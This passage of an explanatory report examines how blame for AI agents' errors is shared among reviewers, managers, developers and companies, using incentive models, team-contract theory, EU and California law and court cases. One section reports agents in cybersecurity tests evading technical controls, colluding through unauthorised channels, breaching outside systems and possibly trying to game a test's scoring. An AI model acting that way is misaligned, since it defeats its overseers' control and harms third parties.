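No experiment appears to have shown that expected punishment makes people delegate to AI. The puzzle experiment comes closest to testing this, since the person affected could reduce the decider's pay. After a failure, deciders who had delegated to the algorithm were punished less than those who had delegated to a person, which should have made the algorithm attractive to anyone worried about punishment. Yet participants didn't delegate more to it than to people. Feier and colleagues think participants didn't anticipate the lighter punishment and mostly chose whichever option seemed best for the person affected.

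Even that experiment couldn't measure the motive directly, because punishment was possible for everyone. The Zurich experiment and its online successor compared games with and without punishment and got mixed results, but their delegates were human. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with an AI delegate.

The evidence for guilt is better. It comes from the ChatGPT game and from the finding that people who left their donation to an AI felt less responsible. But most of this evidence is indirect, and some of it relies on what people reported about themselves after choosing. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions in all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern. Their results support a role for uncertainty in what people ask machines to do, but not in the decision to use one.

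It is also unclear how much delegating to an AI protects someone who fears blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people punished selfish decisions equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that a human gets more of the responsibility when the partner is an AI. People could still delegate because they mistakenly believe the AI will take the blame.

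An AI may be a bad delegate for someone who expects an investigation. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An insurance manager can deny what she told her deputy over lunch, but the instructions she typed for the AI agent may still be on the company's server.

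## How should credit and blame be shared so that overseers keep checking?

On most days, an overseer who reads every case carefully gets the same results as one who approves everything, because most of the AI's decisions are fine. How carefully he reads therefore depends on what he loses by missing an error and gains by catching one, and a company can influence both. Economists have long studied how to motivate people who check on others. Most of their work is theory about human workers, so parts of it need adapting when the delegate is an AI.

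### A small model of checking

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. An insurer's AI agent refuses some claims, and a fraction p of its refusals are wrongful. A reviewer reads a fraction e of the refusals carefully and approves the rest unread. Careful reading always reveals whether a refusal is wrongful, so he catches a fraction e of the wrongful ones. His effort counts as a loss of ke²/2 points per refusal in the queue. Because e is squared, each extra file is more tiring than the last, and k is higher when his working conditions are worse.

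He bears B points of blame for each wrongful refusal he misses. Catching one is worth R points of credit, but people notice only a fraction s of his catches. His average payoff per refusal is

p·e·s·R − p·(1 − e)·B − ke²/2

Reading a little more gains him p(B + sR) per unit of e and costs him ke. He does best where the two are equal, so

e = p(B + sR)/k

up to a maximum of 1. The first row below uses B = 10, R = 5, s = 0.2 and k = 2, and each later row changes one of these numbers.

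| Situation | Fraction he reads if 10% of refusals are wrongful | If 1% are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Half the blame goes to the AI (B = 5) | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| People notice every catch (s = 1) | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Conditions are twice as easy (k = 1) | 1 | 0.11 |

An AI that makes a tenth as many errors gets a tenth of the checking. The customers are still better off overall, since about 9 wrongful refusals per 1,000 get past the reviewer instead of 45. But that is less than a fivefold improvement from an AI that is ten times better. Over part of the range, a better AI even makes the results worse. If 15% of refusals were wrongful, the reviewer would read 83% of them and only 26 wrongful ones per 1,000 would get through, fewer than the 45 at an error rate of 10%. (This reversal depends on the assumed cost of effort, and real reviewers may not react so strongly.)

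It makes sense to spend less time looking for rarer errors, so less checking isn't necessarily a mistake. If a wrongful refusal does 11 points of harm to the customer, the reviewer's blame and expected credit add up to that harm, and he reads as much as is worthwhile at either error rate. If the harm is greater than his blame and expected credit combined, he reads too little.

The second row shows what can happen when people blame the AI. Anger at an AI doesn't make it check its own work, so blame shifted to the AI no longer motivates anyone. The model also assumes that the reviewer can choose how much to read. Overseers without a real choice tend to feel less responsible, and blaming them more can't improve their results.

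### When a bigger penalty backfires

If a manager raises B to get more checking, the reviewer can instead avoid missing anything by blocking every refusal he hasn't read. To see when he would do this, suppose he also bears F points of blame for blocking a correct refusal, which makes the company pay a claim it doesn't owe.

If he approves an unread refusal, his expected blame is pB. If he blocks it, he expects (1 − p)F in blame and psR in credit. Blocking is therefore the better choice for him when

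p(B + sR) > (1 − p)F

Let F be 1.5 points and p be 10%. In the starting case, the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 1.35, so he approves the refusals he hasn't read. Raising B from 10 to 15 increases the left side to 1.6, so he blocks them instead. He now reads only to avoid needless blocks, and his effort becomes (1 − p)F/k, or about 0.68. No wrongful refusals get through, but the company pays about 29 claims it doesn't owe out of every 100 refusals.

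Raising F to 2 at the same time would prevent the switch. The reviewer would read 80% of the queue and go back to approving the files he doesn't read. So the two kinds of blame have to rise together. But evaluators outside the company may see only one kind of error, because a customer with an invalid claim won't complain when the reviewer orders the company to pay it.

### Shares that add up to 100%

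The reviewer is usually one of several people who affect the result. His manager sets the workload, and a developer tests the software. Dividing the blame for an error among them seems fair, but if the total is fixed, it also gives each person less reason to be careful.

Suppose two colleagues can each save their team $100 by working an extra hour, which each would do for anything over $60. Both hours are worth working. If the two split the savings equally, each gets only $50 for the extra hour, so neither works it. A 70–30 split motivates only one of them. To motivate both, each would have to get more than 60% of the savings, which is impossible.

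Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this free-rider problem in teams whose members can't be judged individually. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no way of dividing the team's output solves it. The argument is short when shares change smoothly with output. Members make the best possible effort only if each of them receives the full value of the last dollar they add. But the shares of that dollar can't add up to more than one dollar, so this is impossible for a team of two or more.

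Border calls this a "fake proof" because a sharing rule could include sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof covers such jumps too. If output falls short and nobody can tell who slacked off, each member's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred that member from slacking. In a team of three already making the best possible effort, a member who slacks off a little and costs the team $100 saves himself nearly $100 worth of effort. Total pay must then fall by about $300, but the team has only $100 less to share out.

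The solution is to stop requiring the team to share everything it produces. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus slightly larger than the cost of his effort if the team reaches its target, and nobody gets anything if it doesn't. Somebody outside the team must keep the leftover money. Holmstrom sees this as a new role for the principal. He also sees it as an advantage that firms with partly separate ownership and labour have over partnerships that share their whole output.

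Group penalties may not produce the best effort if members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) shows in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. He proposes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member after a poor result. Among contracts that share out the whole output, this one can produce the best effort in the widest range of cases, but a claims department seems unlikely to adopt it. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Contracts for Teams under Imperfect Observability*, find that the size of each member's incentive should depend on that member's own productivity and on how much they complement other productive members.

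If blame works like money here, formulas that always divide 100% of the responsibility are better for splitting a bill than for keeping people careful. A company can instead hold the reviewer and the manager each fully answerable for the same wrongful refusal. Holmstrom's solution, a group penalty, can still work with an AI on the team, because each person's bonus depends on the cost of that person's own effort. A bonus can't motivate the AI, so the company has to test and correct it instead. The harder problem is that a group penalty requires a result everyone can see, and many wrongful refusals are never discovered.

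### Supervisors who keep quiet

An overseer may also find an error and not report it. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analysed this with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many faults he found. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the principal can observe every payment between herself, the supervisor and the worker, she can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and making the worker's pay depend on the report. But the worker then gains from a false report and can share that gain with the supervisor. If the principal can't see such side payments, the supervisor in this example is useless to her, so she wouldn't hire one.

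Tirole expects the side payments to be mostly favours rather than money. As evidence of such coalitions, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public organisations, where managers struggled to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers. Tirole also argues that long relationships make these deals easier to keep, which could explain why some organisations use consultants or rotate civil servants between posts. These practices are weak evidence at best, since organisations could have other reasons for them.

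Tirole mostly takes the supervisor's effort as given. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. That is closer to the risk with a bored reviewer, who doesn't need a bribe because not reading already saves him work.

An AI agent at an insurer has no money to bribe its reviewer and no obvious favours to offer, but other people may want it to look good. The manager who writes the reviewer's appraisals may also earn a bonus for clearing the queue quickly, and he slows her down if he blocks many of the agent's refusals. The company should probably worry more about tacit collusion between the manager and the reviewer than between the reviewer and the software.

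One remedy is to have someone outside the manager's department appraise the reviewer. Tirole's analysis suggests another remedy, tying the supervisor's pay to a visible result that reflects the true quality of the work. For the reviewer, that could be the number of refusals later overturned on appeal. This is a partial solution because it would miss customers who never appeal.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

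*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows what he finds, or whether he counted at all. If Ann pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

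In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. Bob gets his wage on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can't know which report is right without counting.

Rahman also works out the payments for a monitor who watches a worker. Suppose the owner secretly tells the worker to slack off in 10% of cases, and checking costs the monitor $1 worth of effort. The owner pays the monitor $10 for correctly reporting that the worker slacked off and $1.11 for correctly reporting that he worked. Without checking, the monitor earns $1 on average by always giving the same answer, whether it is "slacked off" or "worked". Checking earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting the effort, so slightly higher payments make checking the better choice.

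Tests can be rarer if the payments are larger. If slacking occurs in only 1% of cases, the payment for spotting it rises to $100. Rahman points out that real payments have limits, so a test works only if it detects the monitor's shirking often enough to outweigh what the monitor gains by shirking.

Adding planted errors to the reviewer's queue has a large effect in the small model. Suppose that 1% of the refusals he sees are real errors and another 10% are fakes that the company has planted. Catching a fake earns 5 points of credit and missing one costs 5 points, a difference of 10. His effort becomes

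e = (0.01 × 11 + 0.10 × 10)/2 ≈ 0.56

compared with 0.055 without the fakes. The company knows where every fake is, so it can reward every catch, whereas people notice only a fifth of his real ones. Raising the blame for a real miss from 10 points to 110 would have the same effect on his effort, but then a single unlucky miss could end his career.

With the tests, the reviewer catches on average between five and six of the ten real errors in a queue of 1,000, instead of about half of one, but his total effort rises from 3 points to 308. That is about 61 points for each additional real error he catches, so the tests are worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal does more than 61 points of harm. Planting half as many fakes would lower the figure to 36 points, but he would catch only three of the ten real errors.

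Planted errors alone also reward a reviewer who blocks everything, since he would never miss one. Rahman's contract avoids this by paying the monitor for correct reports of good work too. An insurer could do the same by planting some refusals that it knows are correct. It would also have to keep any planted wrong refusal that the reviewer misses from reaching a customer.

Rahman lists many organisations that use planted tests. The US Transportation Security Administration put images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors and tried to smuggle weapons past them. Police investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mixed images of known quality with those workers had to check. This is probably the closest example to reviewing an AI's decisions. These cases are good evidence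 that planted tests are practical, but Rahman reports no detection rates, so we can't tell from them how many more real threats the tests helped people catch. A screener could also learn to recognise the fake bombs without getting better at finding real ones.

A bigger theoretical weakness is collusion. In Rahman's example, the worker can defeat the test by telling the monitor what the owner asked him to do. Adding more monitors doesn't solve this. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of self-interested guardians, each watching another, and finds that monitoring is impossible if any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal and rewards and punishments are limited.

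This weakness is easier to manage when the delegate is an AI. A human worker has to know that he is supposed to slack off, but a company using an AI can insert fake refusals into the queue without involving the AI. The company loses some of the reviewer's time but no production. For a reviewer who handles 400 decisions a day at 72 seconds each, 40 fakes would take 48 minutes.

Planted errors are a bad idea when a reviewer has too little time to catch them. That reviewer doesn't have time to read the policies, so he would fail many of the tests however hard he tried. The company could then use the record of his failures against him, although its own quota caused them. Before planting errors, it should check whether a careful reviewer can catch them in the time available.

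### When naming one person works

Managers often advise making one person responsible instead. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, ask when this is more than a formality. They assume a manager who sees only whether the team succeeded and who dislikes punishing innocent people. Holmstrom's group penalty works if she doesn't mind doing so, but it fails if wrongly punishing someone bothers her more than twice as much as paying the largest bonus.

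In the model, success requires work from at least two members. Each member gets a chance to take charge, in random order, and everyone can see what the others have done. Members respond when a colleague who has taken charge asks for help. These assumptions rule out misunderstandings as the cause of failure.

If the manager makes all three members of a team responsible, the first can decline to take charge because another still might. Only the last member to get the chance causes the failure by declining. But the manager doesn't know who was last. Each of the three is equally likely to have been, so she would punish an innocent person two times out of three. She therefore punishes nobody. The members expect this, so nobody takes charge and the team fails.

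Naming one member solves the problem if the others can't lose anything. They have no reason to take charge, but they will help when asked. The named member knows that nobody will step in for him, and the manager knows whom to blame. If she could still punish the others, the team would fail as before. The named member still has to share credit for a success with everyone whose work was essential to it.

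The assumption about innocent people is plausible for many managers, who may have to justify a punishment to the employee or to a court. It is less plausible for outside evaluators. In Zurich, receivers took points even from second players who had made no choice. A company can promise the other members immunity from its own sanctions, but not from blame by customers.

Naming a person also achieves little if he can't get the help he needs. In Li and Schnedler's model, a team in which nobody can get enough help from the others fails no matter whom the manager names. The insurance reviewer has this problem because his manager hasn't given him enough time. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over a decision, which depends on who has the information. The reviewer has the right to block a refusal, but only the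 agent has read the policy. Naming him would satisfy a formal requirement but produce very little checking.

The manager is a better choice because she can hire another reviewer, change the quota or withdraw the agent. The agent also fits the model in one respect, since it is immune from punishment anyway and usually does what people ask. The manager would still need the reviewer to respond to her requests, and he may refuse if she asks for the impossible.

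Unequal rewards are another way to create a leader. In *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, Yildirim (2023) studied teams in which one member's effort can replace another's, as when two reviewers check the same file. He found that paying identical members differently for a shared success can limit free riding, because the better-paid member works more and the others less. This could help when two reviewers each assume the other has read the file.

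### Who should bear the AI's share?

When people assign part of the blame to an AI that nobody can fine, a company can drop that part or assign it to someone else. Shifting it to the reviewer has the quickest effect. In the small model, returning the AI's half of the blame to him raises his effort from 0.30 to 0.55 when 10% of refusals are wrongful. But this works only if he has time to read more.

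Assigning part of the blame to the manager gives her a reason to improve the reviewer's working conditions. Suppose she and the reviewer each bear 5 points of blame for every wrongful refusal that gets through. If he reads 30% of the queue, 7 wrongful refusals get through per 100 refusals, and she bears 35 points. If she hires a second reviewer to share the queue, the difficulty of the job, k, falls from 2 to 1. The reviewers then read 60%, 4 wrongful refusals get through, and she bears 20 points. She will hire the second reviewer if doing so costs her less than 15 points per 100 refusals. If the AI absorbed her share of the blame, she would gain nothing by hiring anyone.

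The developer could also bear the share, since it can make the AI more accurate. But the reviewer would read less as the AI improved, which would undo some of the gain. Halving the error rate to 5% would halve his reading to 15%, and about 4.3 wrongful refusals per 100 would get through, 39% fewer than before rather than 50%. A developer who pays per wrongful refusal would therefore invest too little in accuracy unless something else, such as planted errors, kept the reviewer alert.

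*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) gives a more general reason to care about who bears the cost. When people work on a project in sequence, can collude, and can lose only a limited amount, the principal has to divide the gains carefully, because their private bargains can't be relied on to undo a bad division. The model is about people, but an AI that can lose nothing is an extreme case of limited liability.

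Even if every customer blamed the AI, an insurer could take the compensation for each wrongful refusal from the budget of the manager who chose the agent and set the quota. The reviewer would still answer for errors he had time to catch. The two penalties could add up to more than the compensation, as they should under Holmstrom's argument when both people need a strong reason to be careful.

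## How have laws, courts and companies divided blame for AI decisions?

A company can divide blame for an AI agent's mistakes among its staff as it likes, but laws and courts decide what it owes the people it harms. The European Union (EU) has set duties for organisations that supply or use risky AI systems. It also makes producers pay for harm from defective products, including software. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself.

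| Rule | Who has to answer | What the rule does to them | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI | Requires proper oversight, on pain of fines | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Producers of defective products | Makes them compensate injured people | To products put on the market after 8 December 2026 |
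| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes one possible defence | Since 1 January 2026 |

### Duties for the organisation in charge

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it at work. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

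*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

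The insurance reviewer with 72 seconds per claim would be a good test of these rules. He has the authority to block a refusal and may be competent and well trained, but he has too little time to read the policy. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time for that. This seems a natural reading, though no court can test it until the duty applies. The provision on automation bias would help him less, because he already knows he relies on the agent too much.

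Both articles place the burden on organisations, and neither creates a penalty for the individual overseer. This fits Porter and colleagues' view that people should be able to fulfil the roles they are given. The main penalties are fines, which go to public funds, and neither article provides for compensation, so a person harmed by bad oversight has to rely on other laws.

The high-risk duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.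 A company that installs a hiring system in early 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never come under these duties.

They may not apply to the insurance manager either. In private insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that refuses claims for flooded kitchens probably falls outside it.

### Making the producer pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that producers must pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if they were not at fault. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

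The injured person still has to show a defect. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about an AI system could be nearly impossible for someone who has never seen how it works. The directive therefore gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or its link to the damage, until the company proves otherwise. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists these among the new procedural rules.

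Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because its navigation software is faulty, while the employee who should be watching it is looking elsewhere. If the robot's maker built the software in, both the maker and the software company are liable. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that liability can be joint and several, meaning the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from either company. The company that pays must then recover the other's share, though a small software firm can protect itself from the maker's recovery claim through their contract. If another party had substantially altered the robot before reselling it, that party would normally be liable instead.

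The employee's inattention doesn't change what the pedestrian can claim from the two companies. Under Article 13 of the directive, a producer owes just as much if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce the sum. A producer therefore can't shift its liability to an overseer simply by showing that the overseer missed something. This removes one financial advantage of having a human to blame, though the public may still blame the overseer.

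The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay a claim has lost only money, so she would have to sue under her contract.

Each member state must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June 2026, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has adopted it, so victims in those states may have to use the old rules until then. The EU also planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* Claims outside the new directive's scope therefore still depend on 27 sets of national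 rules.

### Blaming the chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could book at full price and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But he had to apply before the flight, and the airline refused the discount. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also said Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

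The tribunal rejected both of Air Canada's arguments in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. It held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal didn't have to divide blame between the company and an overseer.

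The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) uses Moffatt's case to explain why California needed a law against this defence, though the office said it knew of no defendant who had won with it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

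TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a court might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that somebody else was to blame. To address this, the final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. The state assembly then approved it by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

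Those exceptions may allow much the same defence in other words. A company barred from arguing that its agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This sounds more plausible the more independently the agent works. Judges will have to distinguish the forbidden argument about autonomy from the permitted one about foreseeability, and the law contains no test for doing so. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

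The law also doesn't assign the AI's share of the fault to any particular party. The mock jurors who had to divide fault again without the AI often moved some of it to the user or the victim, and nothing in AB 316 prevents real jurors from doing the same. A claimant usually still has to prove that somebody was negligent. Steep (2026) points out in *Unlimited Liability* that American law generally doesn't make AI vendors automatically liable for wrong outputs.

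### When somebody was supposed to be watching

In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. She had been looking at her phone, and federal crash investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors.

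Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, Vasquez, the overseer, was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family.

This is probably the best-known case of a human overseer taking the blame for an automated system, but it only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had working brakes, and probably enough time to use them if she had been watching the road. However, the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on the crash (2018) notes that Uber also expected its operators to monitor diagnostic messages on a dashboard screen and tag events for later review. The insurance reviewer with 400 files a day has a much better excuse. Uber's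 weak supervision counted for little in the criminal case, perhaps because criminal law usually looks for a person whose own conduct was bad enough to punish. It is easier to show that a driver looked at a phone than to show who in a large company failed to plan for it. Courts can convict companies instead, as the Paris court did with Air France and Airbus, though that took 17 years.

A civil court can divide fault between the driver and the company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

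In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, leaving 67% to the driver, McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had settled with the families separately.

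The jury put most of the blame on the driver, which fits the finding by Beckers and colleagues that people hold the driver primarily responsible when a partly automated car crashes. But Tesla's bill was nearly $243 million, almost three times the $86 million in compensation that corresponds to the driver's share of the blame.

The rules for sharing compensation matter nearly as much as the percentages of blame. Tesla had to pay only its own share. If each party had been liable for the whole sum, as producers can be under the EU directive, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million for the same share of blame, and would then have had to recover $86 million from a private motorist.

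In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that punitive damages have no basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

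The driver's larger share of the blame isn't a very convincing argument against punitive damages. The shares measure how much each party contributed to the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can contribute a third of the harm and still behave terribly. Whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible is disputed, and the answer depends on the evidence about what the company knew and what it told its customers.

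Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of that limit depends on whether the driver's share of the compensation counts. Three times Tesla's part would be about $128 million, which would reduce the punitive award, but three times the whole $129 million would be $387 million, which would leave it unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after the briefs of July 2026. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

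### "A human made the decision"

Patients are suing UnitedHealth, an American health insurer that used a tool called nH Predict, because they lost cover for care that their doctors had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarises the dispute. The patients allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. Unlike Air Canada, which tried to blame its software, it says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

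The case is unresolved. The 90% figure comes from the patients' side and covers only refusals that somebody challenged, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. The company's statement could be true even if its reviewers have never disagreed with the software, because a reviewer who signs every decision is formally the final decider.

To find out who really decided, a court would want to know how often the reviewers departed from the tool's output, how long they spent on each case, and what happened to them when they disagreed with it. An employer also normally has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work, so blaming the reviewers is a weak defence against a claim for compensation. It may work better in public, where customers could redirect their anger from the company to the reviewers.

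### Agents that got out of a test

In all these cases, somebody had given the AI system the task that went wrong, unlike in the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, its agents evaded technical controls, worked together through unauthorised channels and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its August review.

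That phrase is about the future and doesn't assign fault. But blame looks simpler to divide here than in a chain with a separate customer or driver, because the same company, OpenAI, built the agents, gave them their task and was supposed to contain them. Hugging Face had not delegated anything to them.

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* says they were trying to cheat on a security test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents' aim could affect how much people blame them, since the bank-robbery experiments found that blame on the AI depended on whether it had chosen the means itself. Their aim matters much less to OpenAI's position, because the outside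 organisation's loss is the same either way.

If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense. Hugging Face would still have to prove its case, perhaps by showing that OpenAI had contained the agents carelessly and that a break-in was foreseeable. OpenAI could have disputed foreseeability more easily in July than it could after a second incident, because the first is now publicly known. Other companies that run similar tests would probably also find it harder to argue that such a break-in was unforeseeable.

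No court appears to have ruled on who was to blame for the Hugging Face breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Investigators can learn a lot from a company's own report, but it shouldn't settle the company's share of the blame, just as Tesla's account of the crash shouldn't settle Tesla's.

### Who answers inside the company?

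Managers don't agree on who should answer for ordinary mistakes either. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports the answers:

| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | about 25% |
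| That employee's manager | about 25% |
| The company's risk team | about 25% |
| The AI vendor | about 10% |
| Not sure | about 10% |

With answers like these, two respondents picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five. Colleagues at the same company may agree more often, especially if it has a written policy. The disagreement may also be partly reasonable, because the right answer depends on whether, for example, an employee typed a careless instruction or a risk team approved a faulty system.

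Two cases in the same article show how quickly an instruction can go wrong. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At an electronics company, a similar mistake listed a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. (Both stories come from an executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees and so benefits from such worries.)

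The employees who wrote the instructions are the obvious people to blame, but somebody had also let one person's typing error change prices or reach thousands of customers without a second check. That arrangement resembles the insurance manager's quota, which the customer never sees. A company that blames only the employee will get more careful typing but probably keep the arrangement that made one mistake so expensive.

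The executives quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* mostly want to hold people higher up responsible. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells software for handling invoices, says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She says an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that role, and a reviewer answers only for decisions he is actually able to make. Jerry Caviston of Archive360 says a company can't connect an agent to its systems and then blame the vendor. This view suits people who sell software, though it is consistent with the tribunal's decision in Moffatt's case.

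Daria Hvizdalova of Make, which sells automation software, offers a test for whether oversight is real. She says that a reviewer who approves 99% of an AI's proposals is probably a rubber stamp. A high approval rate is a useful warning sign, but it can't prove much, because if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer also approves 99% of its proposals. Planting errors among the proposals would show whether the reviewer catches them.

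### Five layers of human choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a common method for all such disputes. He argues that every AI system begins with a goal chosen by a person, and that human choices shape every later stage. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which sorts these choices into five layers. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the insurance agent:

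| Layer | What people choose | Possible choice at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve | Rewarding the agent for low payouts |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | Training it on old refusals that contained errors |
| Deployment | Uses, permissions and safeguards | Letting a refusal take effect unless a reviewer blocks it |
| Use | Instructions to the system | Telling the agent to keep costs down |
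| Continuing care | Monitoring and response to problems | Ignoring the reviewer's warnings about the quota |

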